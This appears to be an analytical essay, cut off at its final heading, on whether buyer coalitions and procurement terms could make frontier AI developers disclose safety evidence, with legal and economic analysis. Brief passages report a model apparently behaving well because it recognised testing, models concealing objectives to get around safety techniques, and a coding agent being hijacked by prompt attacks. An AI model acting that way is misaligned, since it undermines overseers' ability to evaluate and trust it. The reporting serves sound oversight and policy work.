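# Can coordinated enterprise procurement push frontier AI developers toward safety disclosure?

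## Who buys frontier models and what developers already disclose

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Businesses and public bodies buy access to these models to write software, answer customers and review documents. They can set procurement requirements, which are conditions a supplier must meet to win, keep or be paid under a contract. Large customers have long used these requirements to make software suppliers answer security questions. In principle, they could do the same for AI safety by refusing to buy a model unless its developer showed them evidence about its risks.

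A single customer may be too small to influence a company that sells to thousands. A buyer coalition, a group of separate buyers that put the same requests or conditions to the same suppliers, might have more influence. How much would depend on who has a contract with the developer and on what the developer already discloses, since buyers don't need to negotiate for information that is already public.

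### Routes of sale

The simplest route is to buy directly from the developer under its commercial terms, though a large enough customer can negotiate changes to them. The customer's staff then use the developer's application, or its programmers connect their systems to the model.

Many organisations buy through a cloud platform instead, usually Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's, because they already have an account there and have reviewed the platform's security. Their main contract is then with the cloud company. The developer's terms of use often apply too, but the cloud company negotiates with the developer, so a customer who wants something unusual has to ask the cloud company to get it. Sometimes the developer and the cloud company are the same, as when Google sells its Gemini models on its own cloud.

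A frontier model can also arrive inside another company's software. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, advises small British firms to begin by listing every AI tool they use, including a meeting recorder or the summary button in a customer database. Heaton writes that it is hard to tell which model a surprising number of these tools use, because they send requests to whichever is cheapest that week. The buyer has a contract with the software vendor, which has its own contract with the developer or a cloud company, so the buyer may be two contracts away from the developer. The buyer's requirements can reach the developer only through a flow-down clause, a term that obliges a contractor to impose the same condition on its own suppliers. If fifty hospitals use the same records software, the only company they can practically negotiate with is the one that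 makes it.

### Safety evidence and its audiences

Safety evidence is information that lets an outsider judge a model's risks: test results and methods, known failures, incidents, safeguards and outside reviews. One example is how often attempts to hijack an AI agent succeed. The consultancy Heaton writes for describes a commissioned evaluation that put this rate at 0.00% for one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An independent researcher then hijacked it about 60 to 80% of the time. The consultancy thinks both figures are probably honest. A buyer who saw only the 0.00% figure, and not how the evaluators had attacked the agent, would have had very little basis for judging its risk.

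Interpretability evidence is safety evidence that researchers obtain by examining a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. Anthropic gave an example in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with this recognition, suppressed them and ran tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which its ordinary answers alone could not have shown.

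That result appeared in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to outline its training and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The longest cards run to more than a hundred pages, and they hold most of the safety evidence that developers make public. Their content is limited because competitors and attackers can read them too. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide what to publish by asking who will use it and for which decisions. For procurement, three audiences matter.

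The general public sees what developers are willing to show everyone, which is sometimes a lot. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows how well successive Anthropic models predict text after the first stage of training. AI companies rarely share this data. Kaplan was responding in kind to OpenAI, which had published its own record the month before, so no customer had to ask for the disclosure.

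A customer that signs a confidentiality agreement can see more, such as test results for its intended use or a list of unfixed weaknesses. Other customers cannot see this information, so they cannot compare it with the answers they received.

An auditor or a government tester can go further and examine the model and the developer's internal records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Customers benefit from these examinations only if someone shares the conclusions with them.

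### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

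The word "catastrophic" narrows all this considerably. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. An agent that leaks a law firm's files would fall far below this threshold.

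The public does not see everything that developers report under SB 53. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their own models, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and sooner to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised yearly account of the incidents. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A customer who believes that a developer has published a misleading system card has no claim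 under the Act and must rely on its contract or other law.

It is also unclear how many models SB 53 now covers. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on social media that this figure includes the later stages of training, as the statutory count does. If so, those models fall below California's threshold, and Anthropic could release them without a transparency report. A company that has trained even one larger model would still need a published framework, but system cards for its smaller models would be voluntary. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions.

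New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to the Californian law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. Buyers will therefore learn little from the New York documents beyond what developers already disclose under California's law. Developers must report incidents to the state, as in California, but within 72 hours. According to Government Technology, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will also assess large developers and issue annual reports. That office and the state's Attorney General can each enforce parts of the law, according to the law firm Davis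 Polk.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Like the other two laws, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, from which they can withhold sensitive commercial information. From 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York's legislators included mandatory outside evaluation in their first draft but removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Both states instead require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, and a developer can comply by reporting that it did not.

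The European Union's AI Act mainly requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to document it and to give information to "downstream providers", the businesses that build their own AI systems on the model. The company must also publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy. It shares the technical documentation only with those downstream businesses and with regulators who request it.

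The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. Heaton reports that later that month it sent several providers requests for information about model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Heaton concludes that an ordinary business can now ask for a model's documentation and expect a direct answer, but this seems too hopeful for a company that only uses a finished product. Such a company builds no AI system of its own, so the right to the documentation belongs to its software vendor, which may choose not to share it. The required documentation is also modest. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, inputs and outputs, licence and training data, which an engineer needs for integration, but not a full set of safety tests.

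### What developers disclose by habit

Before any of these laws, developers had begun publishing safety policies voluntarily. Twenty companies have promised to do so, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve published policies in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Eight set conditions for halting development. Seven committed the developer to tests designed to reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. Without such tests, a reassuring result may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

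Companies can withdraw what they publish voluntarily. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

The broadest measure of these disclosure habits is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have issued three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 on its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator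 separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its result or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The index covers models from spring 2025, which have long since been superseded, but its indicators are still in use. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, applies 24 of them to documents that were public by late August 2026.

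The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, both smaller firms that sell to businesses. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

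The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the latest drop comes from a harder test. Only nine indicators were unchanged from 2024, fifty-five were new, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. The group of companies also changed. But there are signs that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed its training compute and energy use, as it had in 2024, and the number of companies willing to write a report fell from fourteen to seven. One company that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on enterprise customers.

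The four companies that sell mainly to businesses, however, averaged more than twice the score of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want assurances because they take on the risks of the models they build on. If they are right, procurement could be a useful lever, but the evidence is thin. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, compared with two of the seven mixed ones, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Amazon, the largest of the four, scored 39, about the same as Google and OpenAI, the two mixed companies that wrote their own reports. IBM scored 95, but for a model family far from the frontier. It put the total cost of one 8-billion-parameter version at about $10 million.

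Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points, and about how much and for what people use their models, earning 25%. They earned 26% for training compute. On testing, the Index shows that companies disclose less as the information becomes more useful for judging a model's risks.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
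| Results of tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk evaluations made before release, with results at release | 4 |
| Evaluations of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |
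| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by recall, and none of the thirteen companies published enough for a buyer to tell how much of a score came from recall. Commercial interest explains much of the pattern, since good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk can expose the company to lawsuits.

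### What buyers could add

Buyers could fill several gaps in disclosure left by law and current practice, most obviously the lack of detail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for summaries, and a developer can satisfy both without releasing any test's method. A customer under a confidentiality agreement could ask for the method, the number of attempts and the failures. It could also ask for results on business risks too small to meet the statutory definition of catastrophe, such as a hijacked agent or a leak of client data.

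California's law also leaves gaps in incident reporting. It defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury, other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers need not report lesser failures, and they can report serious ones to the state without telling the companies that run the same model. A contract can require a developer to notify customers and can give them a remedy of their own, which California's law does not. US federal agencies have begun adding model documentation terms to their contracts.

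No American state will require AI developers to undergo independent audits until Illinois does in 2028, so a buyer that wants an outside check before then has to make it a condition of purchase.

SB 53 does not mention interpretability evidence, and none of the Index's 100 indicators covers it, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and get a full score on the Index without ever having studied its model's internals. Anthropic chose to publish its interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5. Buyers could ask every developer for the same kind of result, though few buyers employ anyone who could check it.

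## When the threat of lost sales makes a developer disclose

A developer that receives a request for safety evidence can answer it, refuse it or offer the buyer something else, such as a lower price. If the developer cares only about profit, it will disclose when the profit it expects to lose by refusing exceeds the cost of disclosing:

q × m × R > C

R is the yearly revenue from the buyers who ask for disclosure, and q is the probability that they leave if the developer refuses. The profit margin, m, is the share of that revenue left after subtracting what the developer would save by no longer serving them. C is the cost of disclosing, which comes from preparing the evidence, helping competitors and attackers, and increasing legal exposure.

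Buyers may also leave because of what they learn. Suppose a hospital has a 15% chance of leaving if the developer refuses to disclose and a 5% chance of leaving if it reads a worrying test result. Refusing adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing the hospital, so q is 0.1. If the result is so bad that the hospital is more likely to leave after reading it than after a refusal, q is negative, and the developer is better off refusing however much the hospital spends.

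Developers also have other motives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It might therefore disclose at a loss. The inequality covers only the incentive that pressure from buyers can add.

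### A worked example

If a buyer spends $20 million a year and has a 10% chance of leaving when refused disclosure, a developer with a 50% margin has an expected loss of $1 million in annual profit from refusing (0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million). It will disclose only if disclosure costs less than that.

If a coalition's members supply 5% of a developer's $60 billion revenue, or $3 billion a year, the same q and m give an expected loss of profit of $150 million. The cost of disclosing rises much less, because a report on a model's weaknesses takes as long to write for one reader as for five hundred, although it's more likely to leak with more readers. If disclosure costs $50 million, a one-in-thirty chance of the coalition leaving is enough to justify it, but even the certain loss of the single buyer isn't, because that buyer's business yields only $10 million of profit.

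The developer may be able to keep the coalition's business more cheaply by offering a discount. If disclosure costs $100 million, it is worth doing to avoid an expected loss of $150 million, but a 2% discount on $3 billion costs only $60 million. A coalition that wants evidence therefore has to refuse a discount offered instead, and its members have to keep refusing even though each could accept the discount and rely on the others to refuse it.

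All this assumes that the developer doesn't replace lost sales. A developer with more demand than computing capacity can sell the freed capacity to someone else. If it recovers a share s of the lost profit this way, the amount at stake falls to (1 − s) × q × m × R.

| Who asks | Their yearly spending | Share of lost profit recovered | Profit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer | $20 million | 0% | $1 million |
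| Coalition | $3 billion | 0% | $150 million |
| Coalition | $3 billion | 90% | $15 million |
| Coalition | $3 billion | 100% | $0 |

With customers waiting who ask no questions, even a very large coalition has almost nothing to threaten.

### Why good sellers might disclose unasked

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers may not need a threat to make sellers disclose. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each seller can prove its own product's quality for free, and that buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If every seller is silent, buyers expect 50 and pay $50. Sellers above 50 then gain by proving their quality. Once they do, buyers know that the silent sellers are between 0 and 50, and pay them only $25. Sellers above 25 then gain by disclosing too, which lowers the price for those still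 silent to $12.50. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain.

Frontier developers have not disclosed as fully as the unraveling argument predicts. In the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, only one of thirteen companies published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. The argument's premises hold poorly for AI safety.

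One premise is that sellers can prove their quality cheaply and reliably. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can stay silent but can't mislead buyers. AI developers, however, can publish a flattering result from a weak test, as the 0.00% hijacking rate for Claude Code showed. If buyers can't tell a hard test from an easy one, a developer with a safer model gains little by publishing its result. Proof also costs money. If each seller in the example must pay $10 to prove its quality, those with quality below 20 stay silent, because even at 20, proof only raises what buyers assume from $10 to $20, which just covers the cost. At a cost of $25, half of the sellers stay silent.

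Buyers must also notice when a seller discloses nothing, understand what that implies and care. If half of them ignore the silence and keep paying $50, and a seller earns the average of what its buyers pay, sellers in the bottom third will disclose nothing. For some safety evidence, probably far more than half of buyers ignore silence, since few companies choose a programming assistant based on its developer's safety research on weapons.

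Finally, buyers must know what a seller could have disclosed. Used-car buyers know that cars have odometers, so they suspect a dealer who won't give the mileage. But buyers can't tell whether a developer that publishes no interpretability evidence found something alarming inside its model or never looked. Neither California's law nor the Index calls for such evidence, so no developer looks bad for omitting it.

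A coalition could supply this missing list. It could ask every developer whether its researchers had looked inside the model for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, and what they found. Each developer would have to answer, admit that it had not looked, or refuse. Buyers could then compare a refusal with rivals' answers, which would put some pressure on developers even if no member cancelled a contract.

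### What a lost customer costs Anthropic

Anthropic's securities filings let us put rough numbers on the inequality for one developer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, which is about twelve times the revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At the third quarter's rate, yearly revenue would be $68 billion, a little more than the $60 billion in the worked example.

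In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. Revenue was less concentrated between January and September 2026, when no customer supplied more than 10% and the largest five together supplied about 25%, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If those five acted together, they would have five times the leverage of the coalition in the example.

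Anthropic's two big customers of 2025 may not be the buyers most interested in safety evidence. Some investors guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, but this is unconfirmed. Both are programming tools that offer Claude alongside rival models, and their makers would probably press for safety evidence only if their own customers did.

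A coalition without the five largest customers would need many members. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. If the top five supplied a quarter of that year's revenue, the others spent about $1.5 million each on average. About 1,200 of them, a tenth of the group, would have to join for the coalition to account for 5% of revenue. Many would also have to work through an intermediary, since 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers.

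A customer's current spending may understate what the developer would lose if the customer left. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth that fast can't last long, but even if a customer's spending were only going to triple by next year, losing that customer would cost the developer three times as much profit next year as this year.

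The margin is harder to estimate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which leaves about 85 cents of each dollar. Its adjusted operating margin was only 15% in the third quarter, but that figure also subtracts research and other costs that Anthropic would still have to pay after losing a customer, so 85% is the better starting point for a lost sale.

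Scarce capacity reduces how much a developer loses when customers leave. In the third quarter, Anthropic took delivery of $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes this as what Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Had some customers left that summer, Anthropic might have been able to buy less of its most expensive computing. It could also have given the freed capacity to its researchers, since it spends more on computing for research than on serving customers. Either way, it would have lost much less than 85 cents per dollar of lost sales.

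Capacity does not appear to have been the only limit on sales. Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that could resell everything at full price would have less reason to discount, though part of the reduction may reflect models that cost less to run.

Buyers' leverage should grow as Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion on infrastructure, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, which is roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can't easily reverse much of this. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay regardless of usage, about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total. If a customer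 leaves when the machines are already paid for and no other customer is waiting to use them, Anthropic saves almost nothing, and m approaches 1. Anthropic does have some room to adjust, as Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can end its large SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027.

The threat in the worked example still looks small compared with Anthropic's growth. A 10% chance of losing $3 billion a year is an expected loss of $75 million of revenue a quarter. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, about seventy times as much. A profit-maximising company would still want the $75 million, but its executives have larger matters to deal with.

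### How easily buyers can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. Its contracted revenue not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, but that is still only about a fifth of a year's revenue at the current rate. A buyer that signs such a deal gives up most of its leverage until renewal, so it should ask for safety evidence before signing.

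Buyers can also switch developers. Many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Sacra, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Google is another direct substitute. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that does not want to send data to China can rent Moonshot's Kimi K3 from Fireworks, an American firm that runs it in the United States and keeps none of the data. Open weights also make interpretability evidence easier to obtain, because outside researchers can examine the model's internal computations without the developer's permission. Those researchers still depend on the developer for information about training and past incidents.

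Leaving a developer completely is harder than moving some work to another. Businesses write instructions for a particular model, test it on their own tasks and connect it to their systems, and they have to redo part of this when they switch. They have more to rebuild if they also use the developer's system for running agents, which Anthropic now sells alongside its models. A buyer that already uses two developers can therefore make a more believable threat than one that relies on a single developer.

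The evidence on why buyers leave is less encouraging for a safety coalition. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review software company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the slower third quarter mainly to Anthropic's models becoming less useful relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions problems with how long Anthropic kept customers' data. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at the cost. None of these accounts describes a buyer that left because a developer withheld safety evidence. If q means the chance that a buyer leaves for that reason, 10% is probably too high.

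*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a dispute with the Pentagon, an unusually powerful customer, could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. Such demands would start a negotiation, but the protections need not include information about the model.

A rival must also offer more openness. Anthropic scored higher in the Index than Google or OpenAI, so a buyer that left Anthropic for either of them would probably get less. By itself, the threat is therefore weakest against the frontier developer that already discloses most. A coalition can avoid this problem by setting the same condition for every developer, because the first to meet it could win business from the others. A developer with 10% of the coalition's spending might disclose to compete for the other 90%, even if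 losing its own share would do it little harm. Smaller developers have more to gain this way, which may be part of why IBM and Writer had the highest scores in the Index.

### What disclosure costs

When a developer already has the evidence, such as the test results behind its system card, preparing it is usually the smallest cost of disclosure. Producing new evidence costs more. If a buyer wanted to know how often an agent leaks confidential files in a particular kind of office, someone would have to build that test. A developer with no interpretability team would have to start a research programme to provide interpretability evidence.

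Competitors may learn from disclosed test methods and training details. Attackers could use a list of unfixed weaknesses to harm the customers who asked for it. A confidentiality agreement reduces both risks but becomes harder to enforce as the coalition of buyers grows. An independent auditor can reduce them further by examining the evidence and giving buyers only its conclusions.

The legal risk became more visible in autumn 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and in October it issued civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas for Axios in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites her source as saying that each subpoena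 is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies.

A safety statement can create legal risk for a developer. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers about something important to them. With both the marketing and the internal records, its staff can compare what a company promised with what it did. Suppose a developer tells a coalition of buyers that it tests every model for hijacking before release, but its records show that it rushed out one model without the test. The answer could become evidence of deception, and a confidentiality agreement with the buyers would not keep it from federal investigators. A developer that declined to answer would have made no such promise. Lawyers worried about this risk will prefer answers too vague to prove false, which are also the least useful to buyers.

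Withholding safety information also carries legal risk. Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. The legal part of C is therefore the exposure from disclosing minus the exposure from withholding. For an accurate and prompt incident report, that difference might well be negative, in which case the law gives the developer another reason to disclose. The investigation has not produced a penalty that could be used to estimate the difference. For comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which equals the stake from the single $20 million buyer and is far below the coalition's $150 million.

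Anthropic's prospectus shows how much the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer disclose. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving out important risks, and Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on them. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Buyers of the model would want to know this too, but the prospectus gave general warnings without the tests behind them, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably downplayed the danger.

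### The case for market governance

Several of these terms could move in the buyers' favour if safety evidence made AI more valuable to them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, base their case for market governance on this possibility. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks can push developers towards safer conduct alongside regulation. In their account, businesses hold back from using AI because they don't know how to measure its risks. They regard this uncertainty as a market failure because it prevents sales that would benefit both sides.

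They express a buyer's view of an AI investment as a risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the return the buyer expects, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a law firm expects to gain $10 million from using a model, with σ at $4 million and λ at 0.5. The investment is worth $8 million to the firm. If good safety evidence halves σ, the investment is worth $9 million, and the firm would pay up to $1 million more for the same model. Firms that had stayed out might also start to buy. The developer would then disclose to gain sales as well as to keep the ones it has.

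Market pressure also has practical advantages, because buyers can change their terms without waiting for a legislature, and a supplier that fails to meet them loses money without having to be prosecuted. Tomei and colleagues cite commercial property owners who, when faced with higher insurance premiums, installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. They also see audits as a way for outsiders to assess a system without exposing proprietary technology, which would lower C.

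Sales since Tomei and colleagues wrote their paper cast doubt on its premise that uncertainty deters buyers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026, while the safety evidence available to buyers remained patchy. Better evidence might have raised sales further, but uncertainty did not keep most businesses away. Tomei and colleagues allow for this when they note that λ is low during excitement about AI. If the law firm's λ fell to 0.1, halving σ would add only $200,000 to the model's value, and the developer would have much less to gain from disclosure.

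Buyers may also prefer protection to information. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have kept up their sales by resorting to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. This shows that buyers can win expensive concessions. But a customer with an indemnity has less reason to ask how the model fails, and the indemnity doesn't protect anyone outside the contract.

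Market governance has the most difficulty protecting people outside the contract. If a stranger uses a model to attack a city's water supply, a law firm that uses the same model to read contracts may lose nothing. The harm then appears in neither the firm's E(X) nor its σ(X), so the firm has no financial reason to pay for evidence about that risk. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Insurance can make developers pay for some of this harm in advance, but only up to what insurers can cover. Anthropic warned investors that the whole industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

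Commercial pressure is therefore better suited to obtaining evidence about hijacked agents, leaked files and unreliable work, where the buyer bears much of the loss. A coalition could demand evidence about catastrophic risk with the same contracts and the same threat to leave, but its members would have to accept higher prices or a less capable model to protect people who are not their customers.

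## How buyers can act together, and what stops them

When a developer publishes a test result, every customer can read it, including those that never asked for it. But only the customer that insists on publication goes without the model while its rivals use it, and it may lose its place with the developer to a customer that asks for nothing. Each buyer would therefore rather let another buyer insist, which economists call the free-rider problem.

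### Why each buyer waits for the others

Suppose 100 companies want the same model, and each would gain $200,000 if the developer published its safety tests. A company that refuses to buy until the developer publishes them loses $50,000 from the delay, and the developer will publish only if at least 30 companies refuse. If 30 refuse, they lose a total of $1.5 million, while the 100 companies gain a total of $20 million.

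A single company, though, loses $50,000 and gets nothing if it refuses alone or with ten others. If 40 others are already refusing, the results will be published anyway, and it saves $50,000 by buying at once. Its refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 29 others refuse. A company that thinks this unlikely will buy, and the other 99 can reason the same way.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a similar problem among frontier developers. All might be better off taking more care over safety, but each fears losing ground to the others if it slows down. The developers' customers face the same problem on a smaller scale.

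Confidential answers prevent free riding, because only the companies that asked receive them. They also remove most of the public benefit, and each new customer has to make the case for disclosure again.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge lowers the risk of going first. Each company promises not to buy from the developer until it publishes its safety disclosures, but the promise takes effect only once 30 companies have signed. Until then, each company buys as usual.

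Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that at least 29 others will join, including a 10% chance that exactly 29 will. Joining raises the chance of publication by ten percentage points, which is worth $20,000 to the company. If it refuses to buy and hopes that others follow, this costs it $50,000 whatever happens, for an expected net loss of $30,000. Under the pledge, it bears that cost only if enough others sign, so its expected cost is 30% of $50,000, or $15,000, for an expected net gain of $5,000.

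The pledge doesn't remove the temptation to stay out. If the same company became 90% sure that at least 29 others would sign, with the chance of exactly 29 still at 10%, signing would have an expected cost of $45,000 and the same expected benefit of $20,000. Organisers can reduce this temptation by setting the threshold close to the number of companies they expect to sign, so that each one thinks its signature might be decisive, but then the pledge fails if a few of them decline.

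Signatories also have to keep their word after the pledge takes effect, when any of them could save $50,000 by buying quietly. The others might not notice, since a company can get the model through a cloud platform or inside another vendor's software. The organisers would need a way to check purchases and a penalty for cheating. If members leave and the number falls below the threshold of 30, the pledge may also release everyone else.

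Companies could promise something smaller, such as asking every developer the same questions and publishing a list of who answered. This would require very little of each company, so fewer would be tempted to leave the work to others. But developers would also have much less to lose by refusing.

### Which questions buyers have reason to ask

A company buying a model mostly wants to know about its own possible losses: whether the developer will keep its data private, how often the model makes mistakes, and who pays if an answer infringes a copyright. It has little financial reason to ask about harm that falls mostly on outsiders, such as harm from misuse or from loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

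Buyers have much less reason to free-ride on questions about their own losses. An answer about where a developer stores a bank's data is useful mainly to that bank, which will ask even if nobody else does. Evidence that a model won't help someone make a pathogen benefits everyone, and the bank's share of that benefit is tiny, so it has less reason to ask.

A coalition also has to agree on a list of questions. Its members can settle quickly on the ones their lawyers already send to suppliers, but a question about pathogens needs someone in each company to argue for it and someone qualified to evaluate the answer. Regulators reinforce the preference for familiar questions. AFME, a trade association for European finance, explains in a paper for technology vendors that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act obliges financial firms to assess new technology products before using them, and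 warns that skipping the assessment can have serious consequences for a firm and its senior managers. A bank's procurement staff will naturally ask the questions their own regulator may later ask them.

Some evidence about loss of control matters to buyers commercially. A company that lets an AI agent work in its systems could lose records or money if the agent ignored instructions, so the company has its own reason to ask whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A coalition that wanted interpretability evidence would probably find it easiest to start with that question.

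### What happened when large purchasers asked about climate

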